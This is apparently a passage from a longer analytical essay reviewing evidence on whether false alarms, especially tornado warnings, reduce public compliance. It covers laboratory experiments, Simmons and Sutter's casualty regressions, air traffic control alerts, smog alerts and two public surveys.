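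The drop looks even smaller given how much the groups' experience differed. An extreme season followed about 75% of warnings in the accurate group and about 42% in the group with overstated risks. If people had ignored the stated probabilities, gone only by how often warnings had come true, and offered the average loss they expected, offers after a warning would have been about 165 points lower in the second group, but they were only 25 points lower. Participants kept responding to the stated probability, and it affected their offers more than their history of false alarms did. Because everyone saw probabilities, the experiment can't show how much offers would have dropped after warnings without them.

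The group with understated risks offered the most after a warning, even though the figures imply that about 81% of its warnings were false, the highest FAR of the three groups. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that repeated missed events had taught this group that the forecasts understated the danger. The participants also received only one or two warnings each on average, so even a high FAR meant very few false alarms. Responses may depend more on how many false alarms people remember, and how dangerous they think the world is, than on the FAR.

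### Whether lost trust comes back

In the models in the previous section, a correct warning repairs some of the damage from a false one. A 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc gives reason to doubt that this repair is quick. Participants received overnight temperature forecasts with large or small errors and decided whether to salt roads. Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, reports that people trusted the forecasts with large errors less and took protective action less often. People who saw large errors early on continued to trust the forecasts less even after the forecasts became more accurate. Adding the probability of freezing reduced the damage. The experiment varied the size of errors in general, so the lasting distrust could come from missed freezes as much as from false alarms.

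Hembach-Stunden and colleagues examined how long the effect of each type of error lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons lowered people's offers in the tenth about as much as false alarms in the last three. Missed events mattered more when they were recent. The researchers conclude that people do not regain trust in warnings once they have lost it. That goes beyond their evidence, because they had not planned this analysis in advance and the group given overstated risks had no run of accurate forecasts that might have restored its trust.

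Forecasters also risk losing trust when they change a forecast, because the change may look like incompetence. In October 2016, forecasters predicted extraordinary winds in western Washington state for Saturday the 15th. Later model runs made such winds much less likely, but Burgeno recounts that the forecasters chose not to downgrade the public forecast. The storm weakened and moved out to sea, so their attempt to stay consistent produced a false alarm, and critics around the country attacked them for exaggerating.

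In four experiments, Burgeno tested whether inconsistent forecasts reduce trust as much as feared. Participants saw a Monday and a Tuesday forecast of Wednesday's snowfall and decided whether schools should close. A change between the two forecasts reduced trust less than a wrong forecast did. The change was also useful information, because it led participants to expect a wider range of outcomes.

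Disagreement between two simultaneous forecasters did even less harm. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn had 349 students decide whether to close schools based on two snow forecasts. After learning the outcome, students rated their trust in an accurate forecaster at 3.51 out of 6 and in an inaccurate one at 2.40. Whether the two had agreed made little difference overall. When a forecaster was wrong, students trusted them slightly more if the other had disagreed, probably because the disagreement had already shown that the outcome was uncertain. Students closed schools 63% of the time when the forecasts conflicted and 57% of the time when they agreed.

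Half of the errors in that experiment were false alarms and half were missed events, so it measures the harm from being wrong in general. Even so, both sets of results support revising a forecast as soon as the evidence changes. Anyone who has published a date for AGI and come to doubt it faces the same choice of whether to revise it immediately.

### Near misses

People may also relax after a correct forecast. Suppose a hurricane arrives as predicted and a family's house escapes damage by luck. The family has no reason to trust the forecaster less, but it may conclude that the house is safe.

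Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested this with imaginary hurricanes. They told some participants about earlier storms in which a house had escaped harm by chance. These participants were less likely to buy flood insurance or to evacuate than people who had heard nothing about earlier storms. In later experiments, the researchers found that the effect depends on how people interpret the escape. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen become less cautious, but people who are reminded how close the harm came tend to see it as a disaster that almost happened, and they take more precautions.

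People who relax after escaping damage usually read too much into good luck. If each hurricane has a one-in-ten chance of damaging a particular house, the house has a 73% chance of getting through three in a row undamaged, so three escapes are weak evidence that it is sturdier than its owner thought.

In cost-loss terms, a false alarm lowers a person's estimate of the chance that the next warning is true. A near miss can leave that estimate unchanged but lower the harm she expects if the storm comes. She may then stay home even if she says in a survey that she trusts the forecasters completely. False alarms and near misses are easy to confuse because the official scores count some near misses as false alarms.

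### Stakes, feedback and samples

Participants in these experiments played for small amounts of money and did not have to leave home, lose a day's pay or risk being killed. In Bolton and Katok's game, 1,000 tokens were worth a dollar, and a full loss cost a student ten cents. LeClerc paid participants $3 for reaching a target balance and a dollar for each additional $5,000 of play money.

The ratio of cost to loss probably matters more than the size of the payments. Protection cost 20% of the loss in the salting experiment and 25% or 75% in the token game. At ratios like these, a sensible person may stop complying after only a few false alarms, whereas at the 1% used earlier for sheltering, it might take hundreds. The experiments therefore used ratios at which the cost-loss rule makes a cry-wolf effect most likely, and the effects they found were mostly small. If people follow that rule,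 the effect on sheltering should be even smaller. If they match probabilities instead, low costs will not prevent the effect. None of these weather experiments used a ratio low enough to show which of the two people do.

Dangerous events were also common in the experiments. It froze on 18 of 60 nights, and half of the imaginary seasons were extreme, so participants soon saw some warnings come true. By contrast, a household that gets one or two tornado warnings a year may go decades before one is followed by a tornado on its street.

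Participants also usually learned at once whether a forecast had been right. In Wiczorek and Meyer's (2019) *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones with the help of an automated aid. Some worked with an aid that was right 90% of the time, more often than they were alone, but they relied on it too little. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in this aid, their reliance on it and their accuracy. People outside the laboratory often get no such feedback, so they may use good warnings less well than these participants did. They may also fail to notice that some warnings were false, which would weaken any cry-wolf effect.

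The reliance on students is less of a concern. Bolton and Katok found the same effect of past errors in a group of mostly undergraduates in the rural north-east of the United States and a group of mostly foreign graduate students in Texas. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found their effect in British adults with an average age of about 35. The short sessions are a bigger problem. Bolton and Katok's lasted about 45 minutes and the British experiment took an average of 14 minutes, so neither can show whether people forget a false alarm over the months or years before the next warning.

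## Tornado deaths and other records of what people did

The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from American tornado records. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings were false. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records cover people whose lives were in danger, but they don't show what those people did when a warning came. Researchers who directly recorded the actions of air traffic controllers and of visitors to outdoor attractions in California found either no cry-wolf effect or a drop in response that probably had another cause.

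### More casualties where more warnings are false

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. When the local FAR was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. These are ranges because they measured the FAR over several kinds of area and lengths of time. They also estimated that the fall in the national FAR over the period cut deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%. The first set of figures would imply about the same reductions for a fall of four or five points, so this estimate is probably not separate evidence.

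A year later, Sutter and Simmons (2010) described their method in more detail in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*. They analysed 20,605 tornadoes, counting any that crossed a state line once in each state. To measure the false alarms that could have influenced people in a tornado's path, they used the share of false alarms among all warnings issued in the same state over the previous 12 months. They rejected the national FAR because it is the same for everyone at a given time, so its effect would be hard to distinguish from any other national trend.

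Their model for deaths has the form

expected deaths = exp(0.784 × FAR + other terms),

so a given rise in the FAR multiplies expected deaths by the same factor everywhere. One standard deviation was 11.7 percentage points, which is like going from a FAR of 70% to one of about 82%. Since exp(0.784 × 0.117) is 1.096, that means about 10% more deaths. The same calculation gives 9% more injuries. The standard errors leave a lot of room around both figures, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 19% for deaths and 2% to 15% for injuries.

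Both estimates are below the bottom of the 2009 ranges. Sutter and Simmons do not explain the gap, but they say they used more county characteristics than in some of their earlier work. The lower estimate is probably the better one to cite as a single number for the effect, because its full model is public and its controls are extensive.

Even a 10% rise in deaths would imply a large change in behaviour, because false alarms can only affect compliance when a warning is issued. If 60% of tornadoes get a warning, a warning halves the deaths, and all of this benefit comes from people who comply, then compliance would have to fall by 23% to raise deaths by 10%, and by 68% to raise them by 29%, the top of the 2009 range. If 80% of tornadoes get a warning, compliance would have to fall by 15% and 44% respectively.

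The cost-loss rule predicts almost no change at a ratio of 1%. Probability matchers would respond to 18% of warnings instead of 30%, a fall of 39%. So if the estimate is right and false alarms are the cause, people under tornado warnings behave more like the probability matchers in the laboratory than like people who follow the cost-loss rule.

### Other differences between places

States with high FARs may be deadlier for other reasons, most obviously housing. Mobile homes made up 7.6% of American housing in 2000 but accounted for 43% of tornado deaths from 1985 to 2007. Night-time storms are another possible reason, since an overnight tornado kills nearly two and a half times as many people as a similar one in the early afternoon.

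Sutter and Simmons controlled for each county's share of mobile homes and the time of day. They also controlled for the tornado's damage rating, path length, month and year, whether it struck at a weekend, and the lead time of any warning. Their other county controls were population density, rural share, income, poverty, education, age, race and commuting times. Mobile homes and darkness therefore cannot easily explain the result, although a county's average is a poor guide to the particular street that a tornado hit.

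Their model does not include the type of storm, which can strongly affect the FAR. *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) describes a small test in which 30 Weather Service forecasters worked through recorded storms. None of their warnings for a supercell, a large rotating thunderstorm, were false, but all of their warnings for a squall line, a long band of thunderstorms, were. A state with many squall lines could therefore have a high FAR regardless of how its residents behaved. This would produce extra deaths in the model only if tornadoes from squall lines were also deadlier than others with the same rating, month and time of day, and it isn't clear that they are.

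A more general problem is that the model has a separate term for each year but none for each state. Its estimate therefore relies partly on comparing different states, such as Alabama and Kansas, as well as on comparing the same state when it has had more or fewer false alarms. Any lasting difference between states that the controls miss, such as how many homes have basements, could be mistaken for an effect of false alarms. The same economists later found signs of such differences. *Broadcast Meteorology and Tornado Fatalities* (Simmons and Sutter, 2012) reports that casualties differ systematically between television markets, and that these markets explain the geography of casualties better than other ways of dividing the country.

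Poor records could also create part of the pattern. Where weak tornadoes often go unreported, more correct warnings will count as false, and the recorded tornadoes will be the more harmful ones. The FAR and the casualties per recorded tornado would then rise together even if everyone obeyed every warning. The population controls should remove some of this bias. Underreporting also can't explain much of the result for deaths, because most deaths come from strong tornadoes, which are hard to overlook.

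Comparing warned with unwarned tornadoes would help to separate the cry-wolf effect from all these alternatives. If false alarms lead to deaths by making people ignore warnings, a high FAR should make tornadoes deadlier only when a warning was issued. If tornadoes that struck without warning are also deadlier in high-FAR states, something else about those states must be responsible. Neither the 2010 model nor the one Cho and Kurdzo built allows the effect of the FAR to differ between warned and unwarned tornadoes.

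### The influence of a few disasters

Simmons and Sutter defend their result mainly by arguing that it doesn't depend on how they define the local FAR. They also calculated it for the territories of Weather Service forecast offices and for television markets, over one year and over two. Simmons says in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes* that they tried six definitions and that each gave a statistically significant rise in both deaths and injuries. This makes it unlikely that they found the effect by choosing a definition that happened to produce it. But they applied all six definitions to the same tornadoes, so any bias from where those tornadoes hit would affect all six results.

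They also rely on the same small number of disasters. Only 347 of the nearly 21,000 tornadoes in the data killed anyone, and just 41 of them caused half of all the deaths. The estimate for deaths therefore depends heavily on what the FAR happened to be in the year before a few dozen storms. Sutter and Simmons acknowledge that a fairly small number of tornadoes drive their results and recommend case studies to find out whether special circumstances contributed to the deaths.

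In the same model, a warning issued 16 to 20 minutes ahead appears to increase deaths by 57% compared with no warning. Sutter and Simmons think this may be an anomaly caused by a handful of deadly tornadoes that had long warnings. They are probably right, but the statistical evidence for this result is stronger than the evidence that false alarms increase deaths (the coefficients are 3.4 and 2.2 times their standard errors, respectively). If a few disasters could produce the first result, they could also have produced the false-alarm result, so it calls for caution.

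The injury estimate is more reliable. Nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone, and in the model, warnings are associated with fewer injuries at every lead time, as one would expect. The coefficient for false alarms is 2.7 times its standard error.

Casualties are a poor guide to behaviour because people who die may not have received the warning. In 1987 a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, 22 minutes after the Weather Service issued a warning. Many residents were immigrants who watched Spanish-language television, and those networks did not broadcast the warning. In the data, Saragosa looks the same as a community that had plenty of notice and failed to act.

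### Newer tornadoes

Cho and Kurdzo, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, repeated the analysis for a different purpose. To put a dollar value on weather radar, they needed to estimate the reduction in casualties from better warnings. They modelled total deaths and injuries using the population in the tornado's path, the tornado's energy, the share of people in mobile housing, whether there was a warning, and the average FAR along the path.

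They also found more casualties where the FAR was higher. The table uses their coefficients to give the change in casualties for an 11.7-point rise in the FAR, which is one standard deviation in the 2010 study.

| Study | Tornadoes | Where and when the FAR was measured | Increase in casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | 1986–2004 | Several areas and periods | Deaths 12–29%, injuries 14–32% |
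| Sutter and Simmons | 1986–2004 | State, previous 12 months | Deaths 10%, injuries 9% |
| Cho and Kurdzo | 1998–2017 | Tornado's path, average over many years | Deaths and injuries together 7% |
| Cho and Kurdzo | October 2007–2017 | Tornado's path, average over many years | Deaths and injuries together 8% |

The last row is the most useful because none of its tornadoes were in the original data. The link between false alarms and casualties is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence in the data from before 2005.

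Cho and Kurdzo's study is weaker evidence about the cause. They left out the season and the time of day because they did not need them for their radar model, so night-time storms could account for part of their result. They also averaged each place's FAR over the whole period before or after the Weather Service changed to smaller warning areas in October 2007. The FAR for a 2009 tornado therefore includes warnings from 2016, and it describes a type of place more than what people there had experienced by then. They attribute the link to people taking warnings less seriously when they are used to false alarms, but did not test this explanation.

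Even if false alarms do cause the extra casualties, forecasters should not necessarily issue fewer warnings. In their 2009 paper, Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times have effects of about the same size, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other. By Cho and Kurdzo's figures, the higher threshold that forecasters seem to have adopted after 2011 would slightly increase casualties. In the earlier example, lowering the FAR from 75% to 72% reduced detection from 71% to 65%. By their estimates for 1998 to 2017, the lower FAR would cut casualties by a little under 2%, but the lost warnings would raise them by 5% to 6%. With the estimates for the newer tornadoes, the net increase is about 2%. These calculations treat the newly missed tornadoes as average, but most of the tornadoes missed after 2011 were weak,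 so the real increase was probably smaller.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Some researchers have recorded what people did after an alert instead of inferring it from casualties. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied the automatic alerts that tell a controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. They used radar tracks for 497 alerts at five American control facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft came too close.

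Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too close to each other. Wickens and colleagues concluded that there seemed to be no cry-wolf effect.

This is good evidence about people doing their real jobs, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect. Unlike people under a tornado warning, the controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they had already spotted the problem themselves. If so, they could have stopped believing the alerts without becoming any slower to act.

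Student pilots in a laboratory behaved differently. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, they did a task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, they complied with it less and got better at the flying task. Their lower compliance was partly a sensible use of limited attention. A family that has to stop what it is doing and shelter is in some ways closer to these pilots than to the controllers, because each false alarm takes time away from something else. Most families also have no radar screen to check the warning against, as the controllers did.

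### Smog alerts on consecutive days

Smog alerts in Southern California show how people can respond less to warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms. People seem to act on these alerts. Neidell reports in *The Dynamics of Air Pollution Impacts* that the estimated harm from ozone, the pollutant behind the alerts, is significantly larger once researchers account for them. This is probably because people limit their exposure on alert days, so the raw figures understate ozone's harm.

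The effect of an alert is short-lived, however. Graff Zivin and Neidell (2009), in *Days of haze*, measured attendance at outdoor attractions when there were alerts on two days in a row. Attendance fell on the first day, but most of this response had disappeared by the second.

Graff Zivin and Neidell explain this by the rising cost of changing plans. Suppose avoiding the smog is worth $10 to a family. Putting off a trip to the zoo by one day costs them $5 in inconvenience, so they wait. Putting it off again would cost $20, because the weekend is ending or the grandparents are about to fly home, so they go on the second day. They may believe the second alert just as much as the first, so this need not be a cry-wolf effect. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the cost of protection has risen while the estimated chance of harm has stayed the same.

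The drop on the second day fits the definition of warning fatigue, but the term is misleading for a family that has run out of free days. Testing for a cry-wolf effect would require comparing second-day attendance after a false first alert with second-day attendance after a correct one. If people returned to the zoo just as readily in both cases, false alarms would not explain the drop. If a shortage of free days is the reason, people should respond fully again after a week without alerts, whereas lost trust might last longer.

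The tornado studies have the same ambiguity. Sutter and Simmons included the FAR in their model but not the number of warnings, so they treated a state with 20 warnings and 15 false alarms the same as one with 200 warnings and 150 false alarms. If states with higher FARs tend to have more warnings, some of the effect they found could come from the number of interruptions. Sheltering for half an hour is easy to repeat a month later, so for most households, responding is less likely to get harder with repeated warnings, as it can with smog alerts. It could get harder for people in mobile homes, who may be less willing to drive to shelter twice in one night.

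### The missing record of behaviour

There is no good record of how many people shelter during tornado warnings, so when Sutter and Simmons estimated how much time smaller warning areas would save, they had to assume that half of the people warned would respond. Researchers can also ask people directly in surveys. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did this in *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that the actual FAR in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action.

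Mobile phone location data could provide a better record, because they show where large numbers of people went and don't depend on memory. No study from 2020 to 2026 appears to have used such data to isolate the effect of earlier false alarms, for tornadoes or any other hazard. Such a study would have to rule out other reasons why fewer people might leave home during a later warning, such as the number of warnings, the cost of leaving or a weaker storm.

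The smaller tornado warning areas used since 2007 would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could compare how people just inside the edge of a false alarm and people just outside it moved the next time a single warning covered both groups. To separate the cry-wolf effect from warning fatigue, they could repeat the comparison for earlier warnings that proved true. Phone data would mostly show people leaving mobile homes or driving to a shelter, and rarely whether someone in an ordinary house had gone down to the basement.

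## Surveys of people under tornado warnings

In two surveys, researchers asked people what they did during a tornado warning, or what they would do, and compared the answers with the share of warnings in each person's county that had been false alarms (the FAR). Trainor and colleagues found that people took less protective action in counties with a higher FAR, while Lim and colleagues found no such pattern. In both surveys, people's impressions of how common false alarms were had almost no relation to the actual FAR.

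Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 storms between 2008 and 2010. After each one, they called landlines in a county that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, finishing within a month so that people would still remember what they had done. Fourteen of the 17 events were confirmed tornadoes, two were false alarms, and official assessments of the other conflicted. To finish in time, they called each number at most four times, and the response rate was only 11%. Of the people interviewed, 31% were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in the counties surveyed.

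Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern states in July and August 2016. A survey company recruited and paid the participants, about a thousand of whom lived in mobile homes. The participants were recalling a past tornado rather than a storm from the previous few weeks.

### What people call a false alarm

The Weather Service has an exact definition of a false alarm, but the public does not share it. Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe one in their own words and sorted the answers into six groups.

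| Description of a false alarm | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then did not happen as forecast | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good cause, by mistake or dishonestly | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of a siren or other warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| False alarms do not exist | 2.3% |

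More than four in five people surveyed understood that a false alarm means a predicted event did not happen. Most of them also volunteered an opinion about whether anyone was to blame, which isn't part of the official score. Some thought a spotter had made an honest mistake, and others thought forecasters had lied to them. One respondent said "there really is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes."

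Trainor and colleagues found no significant link between how people defined a false alarm and whether they took protective action, even though people who think a false alarm was unjustified have more reason to discount the next warning than people who think it was reasonable.

Trainor and colleagues did find a link between how people defined a false alarm and how common they thought false alarms were, though its direction is unclear. In a simple comparison, people who defined a false alarm as an unjustified warning thought false alarms were slightly more frequent. The full statistical model showed the opposite, which Trainor and colleagues call counterintuitive. The reversal may come from how the answers were coded. For several other yes-or-no variables in the model, they report the effect of answering no, such as having "no children" or "no family plan". If they did the same for this definition,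 the two results agree.

Some people also count alerts that the Weather Service leaves out of its score. Lim and colleagues cite interviews in three southern states in which residents counted any watch, warning or siren without a clear tornado as a false alarm. A tornado watch means only that tornadoes are possible over a large area, so most watches would be false alarms by this standard. Many people may not know the difference between a watch and a warning. Carrier Management (2024) reports a survey by Cory Armstrong, a journalism professor at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, in which about half of respondents in parts of Tennessee, Missouri, Arkansas and Mississippi could not accurately define a tornado warning.

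Some people think they are under a tornado warning when they are not. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* surveyed Oklahomans after two storms about whether they had been under a tornado warning, and compared their locations with the warned areas. People outside a warned area were more likely to think they had been in it if they were close to it or were under another kind of warning, such as a severe thunderstorm warning. If no tornado came, they may have remembered a false alarm even though the Weather Service had issued no tornado warning for their location.

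### Perceived and actual false alarms

People report far fewer false alarms than official figures suggest. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate how often false alarms occurred in their local area, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). Of those surveyed, 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio (FAR) above 50%. Lim and colleagues asked a similar question on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answer was 39. The actual FAR in participants' counties averaged 87% to 88%, and about 30% lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false.

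These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because respondents were asked how often false alarms happen, while the FAR is the share of warnings that are false. A family that gets one tornado warning a year and never sees a tornado has experienced a FAR of 100%, but it could still reasonably say that false alarms are rare. Lim and colleagues therefore wrongly interpret a frequency rating of 39 out of 100 as an estimate that 39% of warnings are false.

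There is better evidence that people overrate the accuracy of warnings. Lim and colleagues also asked participants to rate the accuracy of the alerts they had received in the past year, and the average rating was 64 out of 100. If people judged accuracy by whether a tornado formed, the average should have been around 13. Some may have given credit to warnings that correctly described a dangerous storm, even when no tornado formed. People in the telephone survey may also have judged forecasters more favorably because most had just seen a warning come true when they were interviewed.

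People in places with more false alarms perceived them as barely more frequent. In the telephone survey, the correlation between county FAR and perceived frequency was 0.075, and it was no longer significant once the model included other factors. Lim and colleagues found correlations of 0.013 and 0.009 in samples of nearly 2,000 each, which are large enough to rule out all but a very weak link. In the telephone survey, trust in local weather providers predicted perceived frequency better than county FAR did. People with more trust thought false alarms were less common, though the survey can't show which opinion came first.

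This is a problem for the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, which requires people to notice whether their county has many false alarms or few. But a county's FAR is only a rough measure of what any one resident has experienced. Someone at one end of a large county may get warnings for storms that mostly miss her town, while another resident 30 miles away has seen two tornadoes.

### Less action where more warnings were false

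Trainor and colleagues nevertheless found that people were less likely to act in counties with a higher FAR. They asked each person whether anyone had taken protective action in response to the recent storm. Their model of the answers has the form

log odds of acting = −0.020 × FAR + other terms,

with the FAR in percentage points. The odds are the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting. Ten more points of FAR multiply the odds by exp(−0.20), or 0.82, which is a cut of 18%. The other terms include age, sex, race, children, past experience of tornadoes, having a family emergency plan, trust in local forecasters and the number of tornadoes in the county.

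A second model separated people who sheltered from those who only looked for more information or protected their property. Ten more points of FAR cut the odds of sheltering, compared with doing nothing, by 39% (a coefficient of −0.049 per point) and the odds of only looking for information or protecting property by 24%.

The published correlations between the three responses imply that about 37% of people sheltered, 47% took some lesser action and 16% did nothing. A ten-point increase in the false alarm ratio (FAR) would reduce sheltering to about 31% and raise the share doing nothing to 21%. An 11.7-point increase would reduce sheltering by about a fifth, which is close to the drop in compliance needed to explain the 10% rise in deaths that Sutter and Simmons estimated.

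That agreement is encouraging, but the survey evidence is weaker than its significance levels suggest. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result. Their fit statistics imply that the two models used only about 370 and 320 of the 804 interviews, presumably because many people had not answered every question. The effect on taking any action should fall between the effects on sheltering and on lesser steps, but it is smaller than both, so the models also seem to have used different sets of answers.

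A more serious problem is that the FAR varied only between counties. Everyone interviewed in Riley County, Kansas, has the same FAR, so the survey compares 17 counties rather than hundreds of independent people. Trainor and colleagues mention no adjustment for this. Without one, the model counts 20 neighbours who heard the same siren as 20 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of the FAR, which makes its standard errors too small.

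A standard approximation shows how much this could matter. If *m* is the number of people per county and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation in behaviour that lies between counties, the standard errors should be larger by a factor of

√[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Here *m* is about 20. Nobody has published ρ for this survey, so the table uses three possible values. For each, it gives the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a ten-point increase in FAR on the odds.

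| Share of variation between counties (ρ) | Any protective action | Sheltering, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | −29% to −6% | −52% to −22% |
| 5% | −33% to 0% | −56% to −15% |
| 10% | −36% to +4% | −59% to −9% |

The result for sheltering holds up under both adjustments, but the result for taking any action becomes doubtful. Because there are only 17 counties, the correct intervals would be slightly wider still.

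Counties could easily have differed this much because each faced a different storm. The events ranged from false alarms to EF4 tornadoes, the second-highest damage rating, and the model does not include storm strength. People who can see or hear a violent tornado have a reason to shelter regardless of earlier warnings.

The way Trainor and colleagues measured the FAR makes this worse, because they averaged it over three years that included the year of the storm they were asking about. Suppose a county had four warnings in that time and the first three were false. Its FAR is 75% if the fourth came with a tornado and 100% if it did not. People probably act more when there is a real tornado, so low FARs and high rates of action would go together even if nobody remembered the first three warnings. Using only warnings from before each storm would have avoided the problem.

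### No effect in the southeastern states

Lim and colleagues asked people who had received an alert about a past tornado whether they had taken action, "like going to a safe place in your home or collecting supplies." They compared the answers with the false alarm ratio (FAR) in each person's county over the five years to July 2016, controlling for age, sex, race, income, children, type of home and state. They analysed the four surveys in two pairs. In both pairs, they estimated that people took more action where the FAR was higher, but neither effect was statistically significant.

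Lim and colleagues report the change in odds when the FAR goes from 0 to 100%, while Trainor and colleagues report the change for a one-percentage-point increase. Multiplying the coefficient from Trainor and colleagues by 100 puts the two results on the same scale. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The intervals use the published standard errors, without adjusting for differences between counties.

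| Survey and outcome | Odds ratio, FAR from 0 to 100% | 95% confidence interval | Change in odds for ten more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues, any action | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.53 | −18% |
| Trainor and colleagues, sheltering | 0.007 | 0.0007 to 0.08 | −39% |
| Lim and colleagues, first pair | 1.76 | 0.75 to 4.1 | +6% |
| Lim and colleagues, second pair | 1.34 | 0.52 to 3.4 | +3% |

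The last column is more realistic, because a county is unlikely to go from having no false alarms to having only false alarms. The precision-weighted average of the two southeastern estimates is a 5% rise in the odds that people said they acted for a ten-point increase in FAR, with an interval from a 2% fall to an 11% rise. This null result is fairly informative because, if the estimate is sound, false alarms could have had only a very small effect on whether people said they acted.

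The same analysis included the number of tornado warnings issued in each county, so it also tested for warning fatigue. The counties averaged about 13 warnings over the five years. Each additional warning was associated with 1.4% higher odds of acting in one pair of surveys and 1.0% higher odds in the other. Neither increase was statistically significant, and the results give no evidence that people had tired of warnings.

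People who had not acted could pick several reasons from a list. The most common, chosen 1,341 times, was that they did not think the storm was a threat. They cited a previous experience that suggested they were not in danger 868 times, and said they did not believe the alert was accurate 459 times. Disbelief in the alert was therefore a minor reason. Some people who cited a previous experience may also have been thinking of false alarms, but they could have meant a near miss or a storm that passed safely to the north.

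Lim and colleagues then asked how a false alarm would change people's response to the next warning. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, 38% that they would be more likely to second-guess it, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding. People are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and it is easy to agree with a statement that sounds responsible, so the 58% figure is weak evidence for the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The answer about looking for more information may be the most believable, and doing so could delay someone's response by several minutes when a tornado is close.

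A wish to sound responsible less easily explains people's answers about their emotions. On a five-point scale, people rated their relief 1.63 points higher after a false alarm than under a warning, and their gratitude 1.38 points higher. Anger barely changed. Most people seem to feel more lucky than let down after a false tornado alarm.

### Whether the two surveys conflict

Whether chance could explain the conflict between the two studies depends on how much of the unexplained variation in the telephone survey lay between counties. If none did, the estimates for any action differ by about three standard errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 10% did, they differ by about 1.9 standard errors, and chance is plausible. Lim and colleagues also assigned the same FAR to everyone in a county and mention no adjustment for this, but it should affect their results less because their participants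 came from counties across 12 states.

The studies also covered different behaviour. Trainor and colleagues found the largest effect on sheltering, the action that saves lives. Lim and colleagues combined sheltering with collecting supplies, and counted responses to watches as well as warnings. Their survey would have shown no change if false alarms led people to collect supplies instead of sheltering.

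The surveys also differ in how much they rely on memory. People asked within a month can usually remember whether they went to the basement, but people asked about a tornado from years ago may describe what would have been sensible instead of what they did. The five-year false alarm ratio could also include warnings issued after that tornado, which can't have influenced their response. Such errors tend to make a real effect harder to detect.

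The telephone survey has better data on behaviour, while the online surveys allow a better comparison between counties. Most likely, Trainor and colleagues overestimated the effect because they studied few counties and because of how they measured the FAR, and Lim and colleagues used measures too crude to detect a modest effect on sheltering. Neither team questioned the same people before and after a false alarm, which would be a much more direct test.

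Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is unsure whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it. Their evidence supports this only if false alarms also have little effect on sheltering. If the estimate from the telephone survey were correct, extra false alarms would lead to more deaths, though forecasters would still have to weigh those deaths against the tornadoes they would miss by issuing fewer warnings.

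### More action among people who perceive more false alarms

Unexpectedly, people in the online surveys who thought false alarms were more common were also more likely to have taken action. Their odds of acting were about 8% higher for each ten-point increase in perceived frequency. This association was statistically significant in both pairs of surveys, unlike the one for the actual FAR. Yet people who rated the alerts as more accurate were also more likely to act, with odds about 17% to 19% higher for each ten points.

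Differences in how closely people follow warnings could explain part of this. Someone who keeps a weather radio by the bed hears more warnings than her neighbour, most of them false, and may also be more likely to shelter. The model controlled for the number of warnings issued in the county, but not for how many each person had noticed.

The effect could also run in the other direction, because acting on a warning may make a false alarm more memorable. Someone who took their children to the basement at three in the morning is likely to remember that no tornado came, while someone who slept through the same warning may not know there was one. The people who complied most would then report the most false alarms.

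Some people may also choose high numbers on any scale. If participants had understood false alarms and accuracy as opposites, those who rated one high should have rated the other low, but the two ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.079 and 0.033. People who tend to give high ratings may also be more inclined to say they took action, which would make both ratings appear to predict action.

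Lim and colleagues suggest that the public and scientists think about false alarms differently, but the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations. None of the explanations implies that issuing more false alarms would make people safer.

Other surveys do not show the same pattern. In the telephone survey, how often people thought false alarms occurred had no significant effect on what they did. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) surveyed 640 undergraduates at a large university in Nebraska, whose estimates of the FAR averaged 45%. According to Lim and colleagues, students who gave higher estimates were less likely to seek shelter, as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts.

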